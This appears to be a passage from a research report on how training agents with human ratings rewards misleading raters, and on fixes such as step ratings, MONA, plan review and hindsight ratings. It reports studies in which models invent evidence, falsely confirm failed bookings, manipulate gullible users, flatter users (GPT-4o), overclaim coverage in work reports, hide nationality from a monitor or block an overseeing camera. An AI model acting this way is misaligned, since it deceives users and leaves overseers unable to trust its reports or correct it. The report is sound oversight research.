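The theory assumes that raters calculate expected returns correctly and that their choices vary in a precisely known way. Real raters do neither, but dropping these assumptions doesn't remove the problem. Lang and colleagues give an example in which no way of rating leads to the best policy. In a version with coding agents, a careful repair and a quick patch might produce the same log, except that an agent attempting the careful repair occasionally gives up, which the log shows. If raters prefer the usual log to one in which the agent gave up, training favours the quick patch, which always produces the usual log. If they prefer the opposite, training favours giving up. Training never favours the careful repair, whatever the raters prefer, because they can't see what makes it better.

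The theorem depends much more on the rater's beliefs staying fixed while the policy changes. If the rater has accurate beliefs about each new policy, the agent no longer gains from hiding. But the rater's beliefs are hard to keep accurate because they also affect what the agent learns. Filan observed that a rater who thinks an agent is 80% likely to deceive will get one that overjustifies, while a rater who puts the chance at 1% will get one that deceives. The rater's belief is right only if training on it produces an agent that matches it. Emmons and his colleagues considered choosing the rater's beliefs strategically to get better behaviour, but their paper doesn't analyse how training would reach a match between belief and behaviour.

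The theory also describes the end point of perfect training, with unlimited comparisons and a policy that gets the highest possible score. Real training stops earlier, and it can't reinforce a trick that the agent never tries. The theorem therefore shows the direction in which training pushes an agent, but not how far an actual agent will move or how much true reward it will lose. Experiments are needed to measure both. Wen and colleagues found that approval rose while correctness hardly changed, which suggests that the effect can matter in practice.

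In other respects the theory may be too optimistic. It assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment, so it leaves out agents that describe their own results. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. An agent that writes the rater's main evidence has more ways to mislead than one that can only switch off an error message.

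Emmons suspects that the same trade-off also arises outside RLHF, in any process that maximises how good people believe the outcome is, although he said he would want to check the mathematics. If he is right, a developer who skips the reward model and keeps whichever agent looks best to a panel of reviewers faces the same problem.

More complete logs address the cause directly, because they let raters tell apart runs that used to look the same. If the CUDA log recorded every failed command, an agent that hid a failure would no longer look like one that had stopped after installing the drivers. The agent would gain nothing by switching off error messages, and the rater would have no reason to penalise an agent for stopping. Emmons recommends tools that let raters investigate what an agent did on a computer or online, but notes that these tools take time to build and use.

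Better logs cannot correct a rater's mistakes about what will happen after the run. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes raters who lack information about the interaction from raters who mispredict its consequences. A rater might read every step of a run, approve a change to the billing system, and learn only at the end of the month that the change overcharged customers.

A log also helps only if the rater reads it. In a novel-length transcript, another thousand lines could make the important one harder to find. In the theory's terms, $O(s)$ includes only what the rater takes in. A short list of failed commands at the top of the transcript would probably help the CUDA rater more than a complete record of the computer's output.

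## What happens when models are trained on human approval?

Researchers have measured how strongly training on human ratings favours faults that raters miss, but mostly in models that write short answers. Such answers are cheap to rate, and the ratings can often be checked against a known correct answer.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and wrote an argument for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. The team knew which outputs were right because three to five readers without a time limit had determined the answer to each story question, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of its puzzle's tests, 34 on average.

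The story task had two reward models. One, the general model, was trained on 38,716 comparisons from ChatbotArena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers. The other was trained on 8,525 human verdicts on arguments of the kind the model was writing. For programs, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they simulated a rater. People in a pilot study had judged programs mostly by writing two or three simple tests, so the simulated rater approved any program that passed the puzzle's two easiest tests. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

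After training, real people judged outputs from the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Training | Approval | Raters' error rate | False positives |
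|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simulated rater | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column gives the share of outputs that raters approved on questions both versions of the model got wrong. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

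The raters hadn't become careless. They used their full three minutes on the stories both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three cases, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

A developer who measures raters' error rate before training and relies on it afterwards could be badly misled. If training raised the share of violations that raters miss from 41% to 65%, ruling out a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 86,000 transcripts in which raters found no violations, instead of 51,000.

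### How the models did it

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had visible flaws. It would defend answer A for several sentences and then switch to B, or quote a passage unrelated to its claim. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic figures, and the rater cited those figures as a reason to agree.

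The trained model's faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. In one pair of wrong programs, the untrained model put its central check in a separate function, where a rater could easily find the mistake. The trained model used nested loops, and its program passed every test the rater tried, even though it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The trained model also avoided mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

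As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of approval. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and false positives increased much less than with approval training. This suggests that errors in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage. On the stories, raters often marked the control model's answers "unsure" because its training had not rewarded persuasive arguments, so a rater comparing the two models could easily have preferred the less accurate one.

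The team also tried to use the model's internal activity to detect its misleading outputs. They adapted a method that had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own model it did little better than guessing, so a method's success at catching planted deception may be weak evidence that it can catch deception that training produces by accident.

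### A story that nobody gave the model

The experiment on stories had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the model. According to GPT-4o, which they used to check, the shortened stories contained too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, with none of the story.

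So the model usually couldn't produce the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify it. That left sounding convincing as almost the only way to earn more reward. A model that has to quote from a story it hasn't seen will also tend to make up quotations. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model or the added reasoning also made some difference.

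This repair undermines the claim that ordinary training on human preferences fails to make such a model more accurate. It leaves open whether such training makes wrong answers more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human raters. Even if a model is right 72% of the time, its wrong answers could still be more persuasive than before. They also reran only one of the three settings.

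The programming result has held up better under criticism. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programs. The programming result's main weakness is that the reward came from a simulated rater that ran only two tests.

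In a reply on the same page, Wen and colleagues say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The second point applies to some extent to transcripts, because a rater who reads only an agent's final message is in much the same position as a reward model that sees the argument without the story. The shortened inputs are harder to justify for agents, because an agent normally has access to the record of its own actions and can therefore report them accurately. In the repaired experiment, a model that could find the right answer did learn to give it.

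Even without these faults, it would be hard to generalise from the experiment to agent transcripts. Raters with an hour would catch more than raters with three minutes, but an agent can hide a mistake in many more places in a novel-length transcript. Newer models are much better at both tasks and probably also much better at arguing for a wrong answer. Nobody knows which of these differences matters most.

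### Training on users who can be flattered

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) replaced paid raters with language models that played users and rated each conversation good or bad. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the test situations. Each round of training used the highest-rated conversations as examples to follow and the lowest-rated as examples to avoid.

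In one of the four situations, which comes close to an agent transcript, a real language model learned to hide errors like the one in the CUDA example. A user asks the chatbot to book a flight or a restaurant table, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users who hear about the error tend to give low ratings. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It told a couple that their table for an anniversary dinner was reserved, even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information. At other times it tried to talk users out of booking, or carried on as though it had never tried to book.

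In another situation, users asked for support with something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs again. When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users susceptible and gave the chatbot notes on each user's character. It learned to manipulate the susceptible users and behave well with the rest. In one test, a chef admitted he had been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot praised his courage and offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his family and staff were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

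Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language didn't reveal the problem. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same on them as it had before training, so a developer who looked only at average scores would have missed the change.

Two attempted fixes did little good. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on the standard tests. The researchers also had an AI judge remove conversations with harmful replies. In the booking task this stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. For example, it warned someone who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. A reviewer would find this harder to recognise as misconduct than a false booking confirmation.

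The researchers wrote the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real people do. It does show that a model with safety training can quickly learn to target users who reward bad behaviour, even when such users are rare. Paid raters are harder to target. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But an agent knows what kind of task it is doing, so training could still make it careless on the kinds that raters judge inaccurately.

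### Thumbs up for GPT-4o

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because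 people sometimes prefer agreement. It calls this an early assessment and gives no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the sycophantic model. It did well on automatic tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response.

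OpenAI's trials with users rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had just begun to use as a reward, so a model that had learned to please users was bound to do well in them. The expert testers judged the model differently from users and had a written description of how it should behave, so their concerns deserved more weight than their small share of the evidence suggested. A developer who trains an agent on safety ratings has the same problem if the raters who supply the reward also decide whether the agent is safe to release.

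After monitoring the release for two days, OpenAI concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its later account, it announced changes to the release process. Problems such as deception can now stop a release even if the only evidence is a tester's impression, and sycophancy has its own tests. OpenAI did not say in either account that it would stop training on users' ratings.

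This is stronger evidence than a simulation, because real people supplied the feedback and a large company with several layers of checks missed the result. But the users were judging replies to their own messages, which invites flattery in a way that reading a stranger's transcript doesn't. A paid rater who has been asked to find unauthorised logins has less reason to reward an agent for being agreeable.

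### When human preferences improved the result

Training on human preferences has also improved models on measures that the raters didn't control. In the repaired story experiment, the reward model had learned from ChatbotArena users, and the gain from 49% to 72% was measured against an answer key. In the 2017 robot experiment, robots trained with 700 human labels did almost as well as robots trained on the simulator's real reward.

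In both cases, the scorer had the information needed to judge the result. A person watching a robot can see whether it moves properly, and a reward model with the full story can compare an argument with the text. When the reward model did not have the story, training on the same kind of preferences did not improve accuracy. This supports the case for better logs.

Other results are harder to interpret. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a small model, Gemma2-2B, trained on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Two of the researchers compared 200 of its answers with reference answers and preferred the trained model's in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases. These percentages again measure what people like, and a persuasive answer can sway researchers too.

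*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, a model received higher ratings but became less honest. The share of its answers given the top rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. In a test where it acted as a shopping assistant, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers counted: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to mislead. The billing agent's final message is an example of the last kind, because everything in it was true.

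*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no sign that preference training makes models more likely to appear to help with a harmful request while deliberately giving a useless answer. Among six public versions of models from two families, those with preference training did this slightly less than those without, but the difference was well within what chance would produce. With so few models, the comparison could have detected only a large effect. The preferences used in this kind of training can also come from AI judges, so the result is weak evidence about human raters in particular.

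### Agents that report more than they did

A hurried rater is more likely to read an agent's final report than any other part of the transcript. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 of these reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done. They found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent hadn't run a test.

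The team also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent, asked to fix errors about missing database tables, added code to create them and said the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run. Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time. A rater who wants to catch such claims must do part of that checking without a user who has already noticed the failure.

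In a controlled test, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents based on twelve recent models to review collections of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). Every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. They also asked each agent to state what its review had covered, which gave it an obvious place to admit a gap. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

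By this lenient standard, agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those they claimed to have reviewed everything, and in 213 they didn't mention the skipped files. The final report alone would therefore have misled a rater in 55% of all runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

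The models misled in different ways. The table shows four of them, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Claimed full coverage falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok-4.6's reports seldom contained false claims but usually left out what it had skipped. Raters who penalised only false statements would rate it above Claude Opus 5, although it covered every file less than half as often. Smyth and colleagues used an AI judge to classify the reports, but they identified the files the agent had opened from its tool calls. A developer could show raters that list at almost no cost.

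Agents' reports seem much more reliable when they admit falling short than when they claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, reports nine final accounts that the records didn't support, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 accounts that admitted partial completion or failure. Thirty accounts is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that raters should focus their checking on claims of success. If raters give lower marks to agents that admit failure, training will discourage the reports that seem most reliable.

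Reports from users cover a wider range of misconduct. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents described in public posts, including 237 of unauthorised access. An AI classifier sorted the posts, and nobody has verified the events. People seldom post about successful runs, so the collection can't show how common such incidents are.

None of these studies shows that human ratings caused the misreporting, because none compares agents before and after training on ratings. AI judges can also reward unfounded claims. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to predict the results of an agent's actions. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate.

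### The missing experiment

A brief search found no study that trained an agent on human ratings of long transcripts, though developers may have done this without publishing it. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) is among the closest published work, and it provides pairs of complete agent runs for testing reward models. A panel of AI judges scored the runs, another AI judge compared the two in each pair, and people only audited a sample. The two human annotators agreed well, with kappas between 0.71 and 0.86, so collecting consistent preferences about whole runs seems feasible, at least with a detailed rubric.

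The missing experiment could follow Wen and colleagues' design. Researchers would give an agent tasks with a tempting forbidden shortcut, such as using the database password in the billing example, and use software that the agent couldn't influence to record everything it did. They would train one copy of the agent on ratings from people with ordinary time limits and another on verdicts from judges who had the full record. New raters would then judge both copies under the same time limits as the first raters.

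At the lower wage used earlier, 5,000 ordinary half-hour ratings would cost $50,000. The fully informed verdicts would cost more, unless the researchers had planted the forbidden shortcut themselves so that the recorder could detect it automatically. If violations and missed violations both rose in the first copy but not in the second, the raters' blind spots would be the likely cause. If they rose in neither, gaming would look like a smaller problem for agents than the experiments on short answers suggest.

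## Does it help to rate single steps, or outcomes seen later?

In the training experiments described so far, raters gave one verdict on a whole output soon after it was finished. Developers can also ask raters to judge separate steps, a plan, or the consequences of a run. Each choice changes what an agent can gain by misleading its raters.

### One run, rated two ways

Outcome feedback rates the result of a run, and process feedback rates its individual steps. With outcome feedback, the billing agent gets full marks for its repair, and training reinforces everything it did, including the database login. With process feedback, a rater approves the test run and the rounding fix but rejects the login at step 14, so training can discourage the login without discouraging the repair.

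Process feedback costs more. At $20 an hour, one pass-or-fail reading in Sun and colleagues' study cost at most about $5, while one full list of errors in Deshpande and colleagues' study cost $10 to $13.

Rating single steps costs more, but it finds faults that outcome ratings miss because the final result is still right. Huang and colleagues describe a run in which several agents had to name an actor who owned a radio station. The final answer was right, but one agent had wasted eight search cycles on unhelpful questions, and another had confirmed that the owner was an actor just after reasoning that he was a software engineer. In the escape-room runs of Ma and colleagues, between 7.7% and 30.4% of failed actions, depending on the model, happened in puzzles that the agents still solved.

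### From 10,000 step labels to 800,000

The first large comparison used school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed raters a problem, a correct solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the model's first major mistake. Steps before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, so raters could label a whole solution with one mark. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

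The two kinds of feedback led to similar error rates on final answers. When a reward model chose among many attempts, models trained on final answers alone got 16.6% of problems wrong, and models that imitated human-written solutions got 14.8% wrong. The difference in reasoning was larger, as 12.4% of the outcome-trained model's correct answers contained a faulty step, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with step ratings.

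These figures are noisy because the raters disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. Reward models trained only on final answers were a cheaper alternative to process feedback. They agreed more closely with the step labels than with the final-answer labels they were trained on, and training against one cut the share of faulty reasoning to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold beyond the problems they studied. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so the answer is good evidence about the steps. This is less true for agents, because a forbidden shortcut often improves the result.

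*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) moved to harder problems and collected 800,000 human labels of single steps. Its process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the advantage of process supervision over outcome feedback at about 8%.

A large developer could afford 800,000 step labels even on agent transcripts. The 1,794 coding transcripts that Zhao and colleagues labelled averaged about 35 steps, so 800,000 steps would come from 23,000 such transcripts. At 40 minutes each, reading them would take 15,000 hours and cost $300,000.

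### Where the human step labels went

Some developers have paid people to label agents' steps. For *Mobile-R1* (2025), which trained an agent to operate a phone, annotators checked each step, rewrote faulty or redundant reasoning and corrected wrong tool calls. But most of the recently published methods use software for this.

In *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025), people or automatic checkers decide only whether a whole run succeeded, and a model writes the step-by-step detail. The report calls this a significant advance on labelling each step. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), a language model picks out the steps that made real progress. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses an AI judge to sort the reasoning behind correct answers into useful steps and four kinds of less useful ones. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) checks each stage of a run with code where possible and with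 an AI judge otherwise. *CUARewardBench* (2025) uses labels for single steps to test reward models.

Cost explains much of this shift. *MM-PRM* (2025) calls human step labels costly, slow and hard to scale, and describes a popular substitute in which software has the model continue many times from a given step and records how often it reaches the right result. If it usually does, the step counts as good.

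For safety ratings, this substitute could be worse than no step labels, because the labels look like process feedback but contain only information about outcomes. The billing agent succeeds more often when it uses the forbidden database, so the software would label logging in to it as an excellent step.

Agents can game step ratings as well. *OpenReward* (2025) describes training a judge that could search for evidence before giving its verdict. The judge searched too little when only the final verdict earned a reward, and too much when searching earned a reward regardless of the verdict. The researchers therefore rewarded searches only when the verdict was right. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes more generally that each added reward gives the policy something new to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of the same risk in training directly on the scores of models that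 rate steps.

### Paying for each step separately

Even accurate step ratings leave a gap, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds them up. A step with a mediocre rating can still pay if it makes later steps look better. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove that incentive. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and the method works like this:

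1. The agent takes one step.
2. An overseer, meaning whoever supplies the reward, judges the step without seeing what happens next. The reward is $r = r^I + r^A$, where $r^I$ is the step's immediate value and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much it improves the prospects for the rest of the task.
3. Training treats the step as if it were a complete run. It makes the step more or less likely according to $r$ alone, and no later reward flows back to it.

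Suppose the billing agent can switch off error messages at step 5. The overseer sees little use in this and rates it 0.4, compared with 0.5 for leaving them on. With the messages off, a later failure goes unnoticed, which raises the average final rating by 0.3. Ordinary training counts that later gain, so switching the messages off scores 0.7 against 0.5 and the agent learns to do it. MONA uses only the overseer's ratings of the step, 0.4 and 0.5, so the agent learns to leave them on. This works even if the overseer never discovers the trick, as long as they see no particular merit in its first step.

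The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

### Three small tests of MONA

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An AI judge rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA version scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests, although both versions received the same ratings.

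In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then used its summary to decide on the loan. The researchers had built the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could score at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. With ordinary training, the model exceeded this limit because it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality hardly ever flagged the summaries. With MONA, the model scored close to 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference.

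In the third, an agent on a simple grid had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes. Training with MONA didn't, and it even corrected an agent that started out blocking the camera in every run.

In these experiments, step ratings alone didn't stop the gaming, since it still occurred in ordinary training with the same ratings. The experiments are weaker evidence about long transcripts rated by people, because both language-model tasks had only two steps and the approval came from AI judges or formulas. The researchers also designed each task to contain a particular trick.

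*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from a model that had learned to recognise good and bad behaviour, which is closer to a real overseer than a perfect formula. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, while the original experiment used about a million. The lack of cheating is hard to credit to MONA, because the agent had barely learned to push a box into the hole and may not have had time to learn to block the camera either.

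### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it. If the overseer could perfectly predict how much each step would contribute under the best policy, MONA would lose no performance. If the approval equals the result an expert would expect to get from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

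For real overseers, the loss is somewhere in between, and developers can adjust it by training the agent to optimize over a few future steps. On the grid, an agent trained with inaccurate approval did better when training covered more future steps, but when it covered too many, the agent blocked the camera again.

The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the systems were too weak and too little was at stake to justify the loss. They gave that advice in January 2025, 18 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it is worth reconsidering.

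MONA does not prevent an agent from deceiving its overseer within a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The billing agent could run a harmless-sounding script that contains the database query, and an overseer who expects the script to help would approve it. The agent can also still gain by persuading the overseer that a step will turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both limits and recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately.

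If a person needed one minute to rate each step (an assumed figure), rating a 35-step run would cost $12, and rating a run of 156 steps, the average in LongRCA Bench, would cost $52. The judgments are also harder than those in an ordinary review. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the first outward sign of failure often came well after the decisive mistake, so an overseer who can't see later steps would have to recognise the mistake as the agent made it.

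### Rating the plan before the run

A developer could instead ask people to rate a plan written by the agent. Farquhar and colleagues argue that evaluating a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out, so they expect predictions of a step's usefulness to work well as approval. They didn't test ratings of complete plans.

Rating plans could save a lot of money. A 500-word plan takes two minutes to read. If the rater spends three more minutes thinking about it, the verdict costs $1.67, about an eighth of the price of one TRAIL reading. The rater can also stop a bad plan before it does any harm. For example, if the billing agent proposes to read invoices in the live database, the rater can refuse before the agent sees customers' data. Claude Code's users often refuse plans, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety.

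The agent can't get a plan approved by making a finished result look better than it is, but it can write a vague plan. For example, "Examine a sample invoice" sounds harmless but leaves out where the invoice will come from. Training on these ratings would favour such wording unless raters marked it down. The agent might also write a good plan and then do something else, particularly if training also rewards it for passing the tests.

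A person or program therefore has to compare the run with the plan. If the plan had to list the systems, files and accounts the agent would use, software could do part of this cheaply by checking the log for access to anything else. A person would then read only the runs that departed from their plans. Changes of plan would add to the cost, since an agent often can't know what a task requires until it has started.

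### Waiting for the consequences

People rating a plan or a single step have to predict its consequences, and an agent can get higher ratings by making those predictions too optimistic. *RLHS*, by Liang and colleagues at Princeton University, proposes that people rate an interaction only after seeing its consequences. If waiting is impractical or could hurt someone, a model simulates the consequences instead. The simulation needn't be very accurate, as long as the AI being rated can't bias it in its own favour.

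The researchers tested this with shopping chatbots. A customer needed, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot had information about the products' features. One version was trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other on ratings given after the customer found out whether the purchase met the requirement. During training, a larger language model played the customer and supplied the ratings.

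Then 200 people each used one of the two chatbots, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, which counted as regret. Benefit was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product. A suitable product scored less if a cheaper one would also have met the requirement.

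| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served customers better. The study was also cheap, since participants took about five minutes and earned $1.10 each. But the consequence was only one line of on-screen text about a hypothetical purchase.

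There is also little evidence that the AI customer rated like a person. In a separate study, its preference matched that of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, but with so few scenarios, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 26%.

Rating outcomes later catches only the problems that the outcome reveals. In one failure that the researchers report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable option, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer got adjustable racks and never learned about the cheaper machine. Similarly, a month of correct invoices would make the billing agent's repair look excellent but reveal nothing about the login.

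### Predictions or results

Raters who judge a step early can be misled about its consequences, but waiting for the outcome rewards whatever made the result look good. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of late rating on the loan task by having an unchanging copy of the model make the decision from each summary, then using the result as approval for that summary. The gaming came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy's decisions. They therefore prefer early ratings for future systems much more capable than people, combined with other methods to guard against single steps that are deceptive.

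The two results are compatible, because a customer can check a television's resolution independently of what the chatbot said, whereas the loan model wrote the text from which the copy produced the outcome. Most agents are closer to the loan model, since they write the code, edit the files and sometimes build the tests that later show whether the work succeeded. Late ratings should therefore be most useful for consequences that the agent can't arrange, such as customer complaints or a bank's own record of payments.

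Outcome ratings also arrive late. If raters wait a month to see whether the invoices are right, their ratings may be out of date before developers can train on them. Simulation avoids the wait, but somebody has to build a simulator that covers what a real billing system does.

| What people rate | Gaming it makes harder | Gaming it leaves open | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, with ordinary training | Hiding visible faults behind a good result | Harmless-looking steps that pay off later | Two to three times the reading of a pass-or-fail verdict |
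| Steps, with MONA | Plans whose point the overseer doesn't see | One deceptive step, or a persuasive case for it | A prediction for every step, and some lost performance |
| The plan | Flattering reports of finished work | Vague plans and departures from them | About five minutes, plus a check of the run |
| The later outcome | Promises that the outcome disproves | Faults it doesn't show, and staged results | A delay or a simulator |

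A developer could reward agents on early ratings and use later outcomes to check the raters. Suppose raters approve 1,000 billing repairs and investigators follow 50 of them for a month. If ten of the 50 overcharge customers, the investigators should work out what the raters overlooked, so that the raters can be given better instructions or more information. If the developer instead trained the reward model directly on the monthly results, the agent would again gain by making those results look good.

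## Can AI systems help the raters or replace them?

Rating steps, plans or later outcomes takes raters more time or skill. A language model can read a long transcript in minutes, so a developer can use one to show raters where to look, or replace the raters and train on the model's own ratings. Either way, training depends on a second AI system, which may make mistakes and could in principle be dishonest.

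### Showing raters where to look

A critique model reads an output and lists its faults. For the billing agent, a one-sentence critique would be enough: "Step 14 logs in to the live database, which the instruction forbids." A rater can confirm this by reading two passages. Without the critique, the rater would have to search the whole transcript to find the login.

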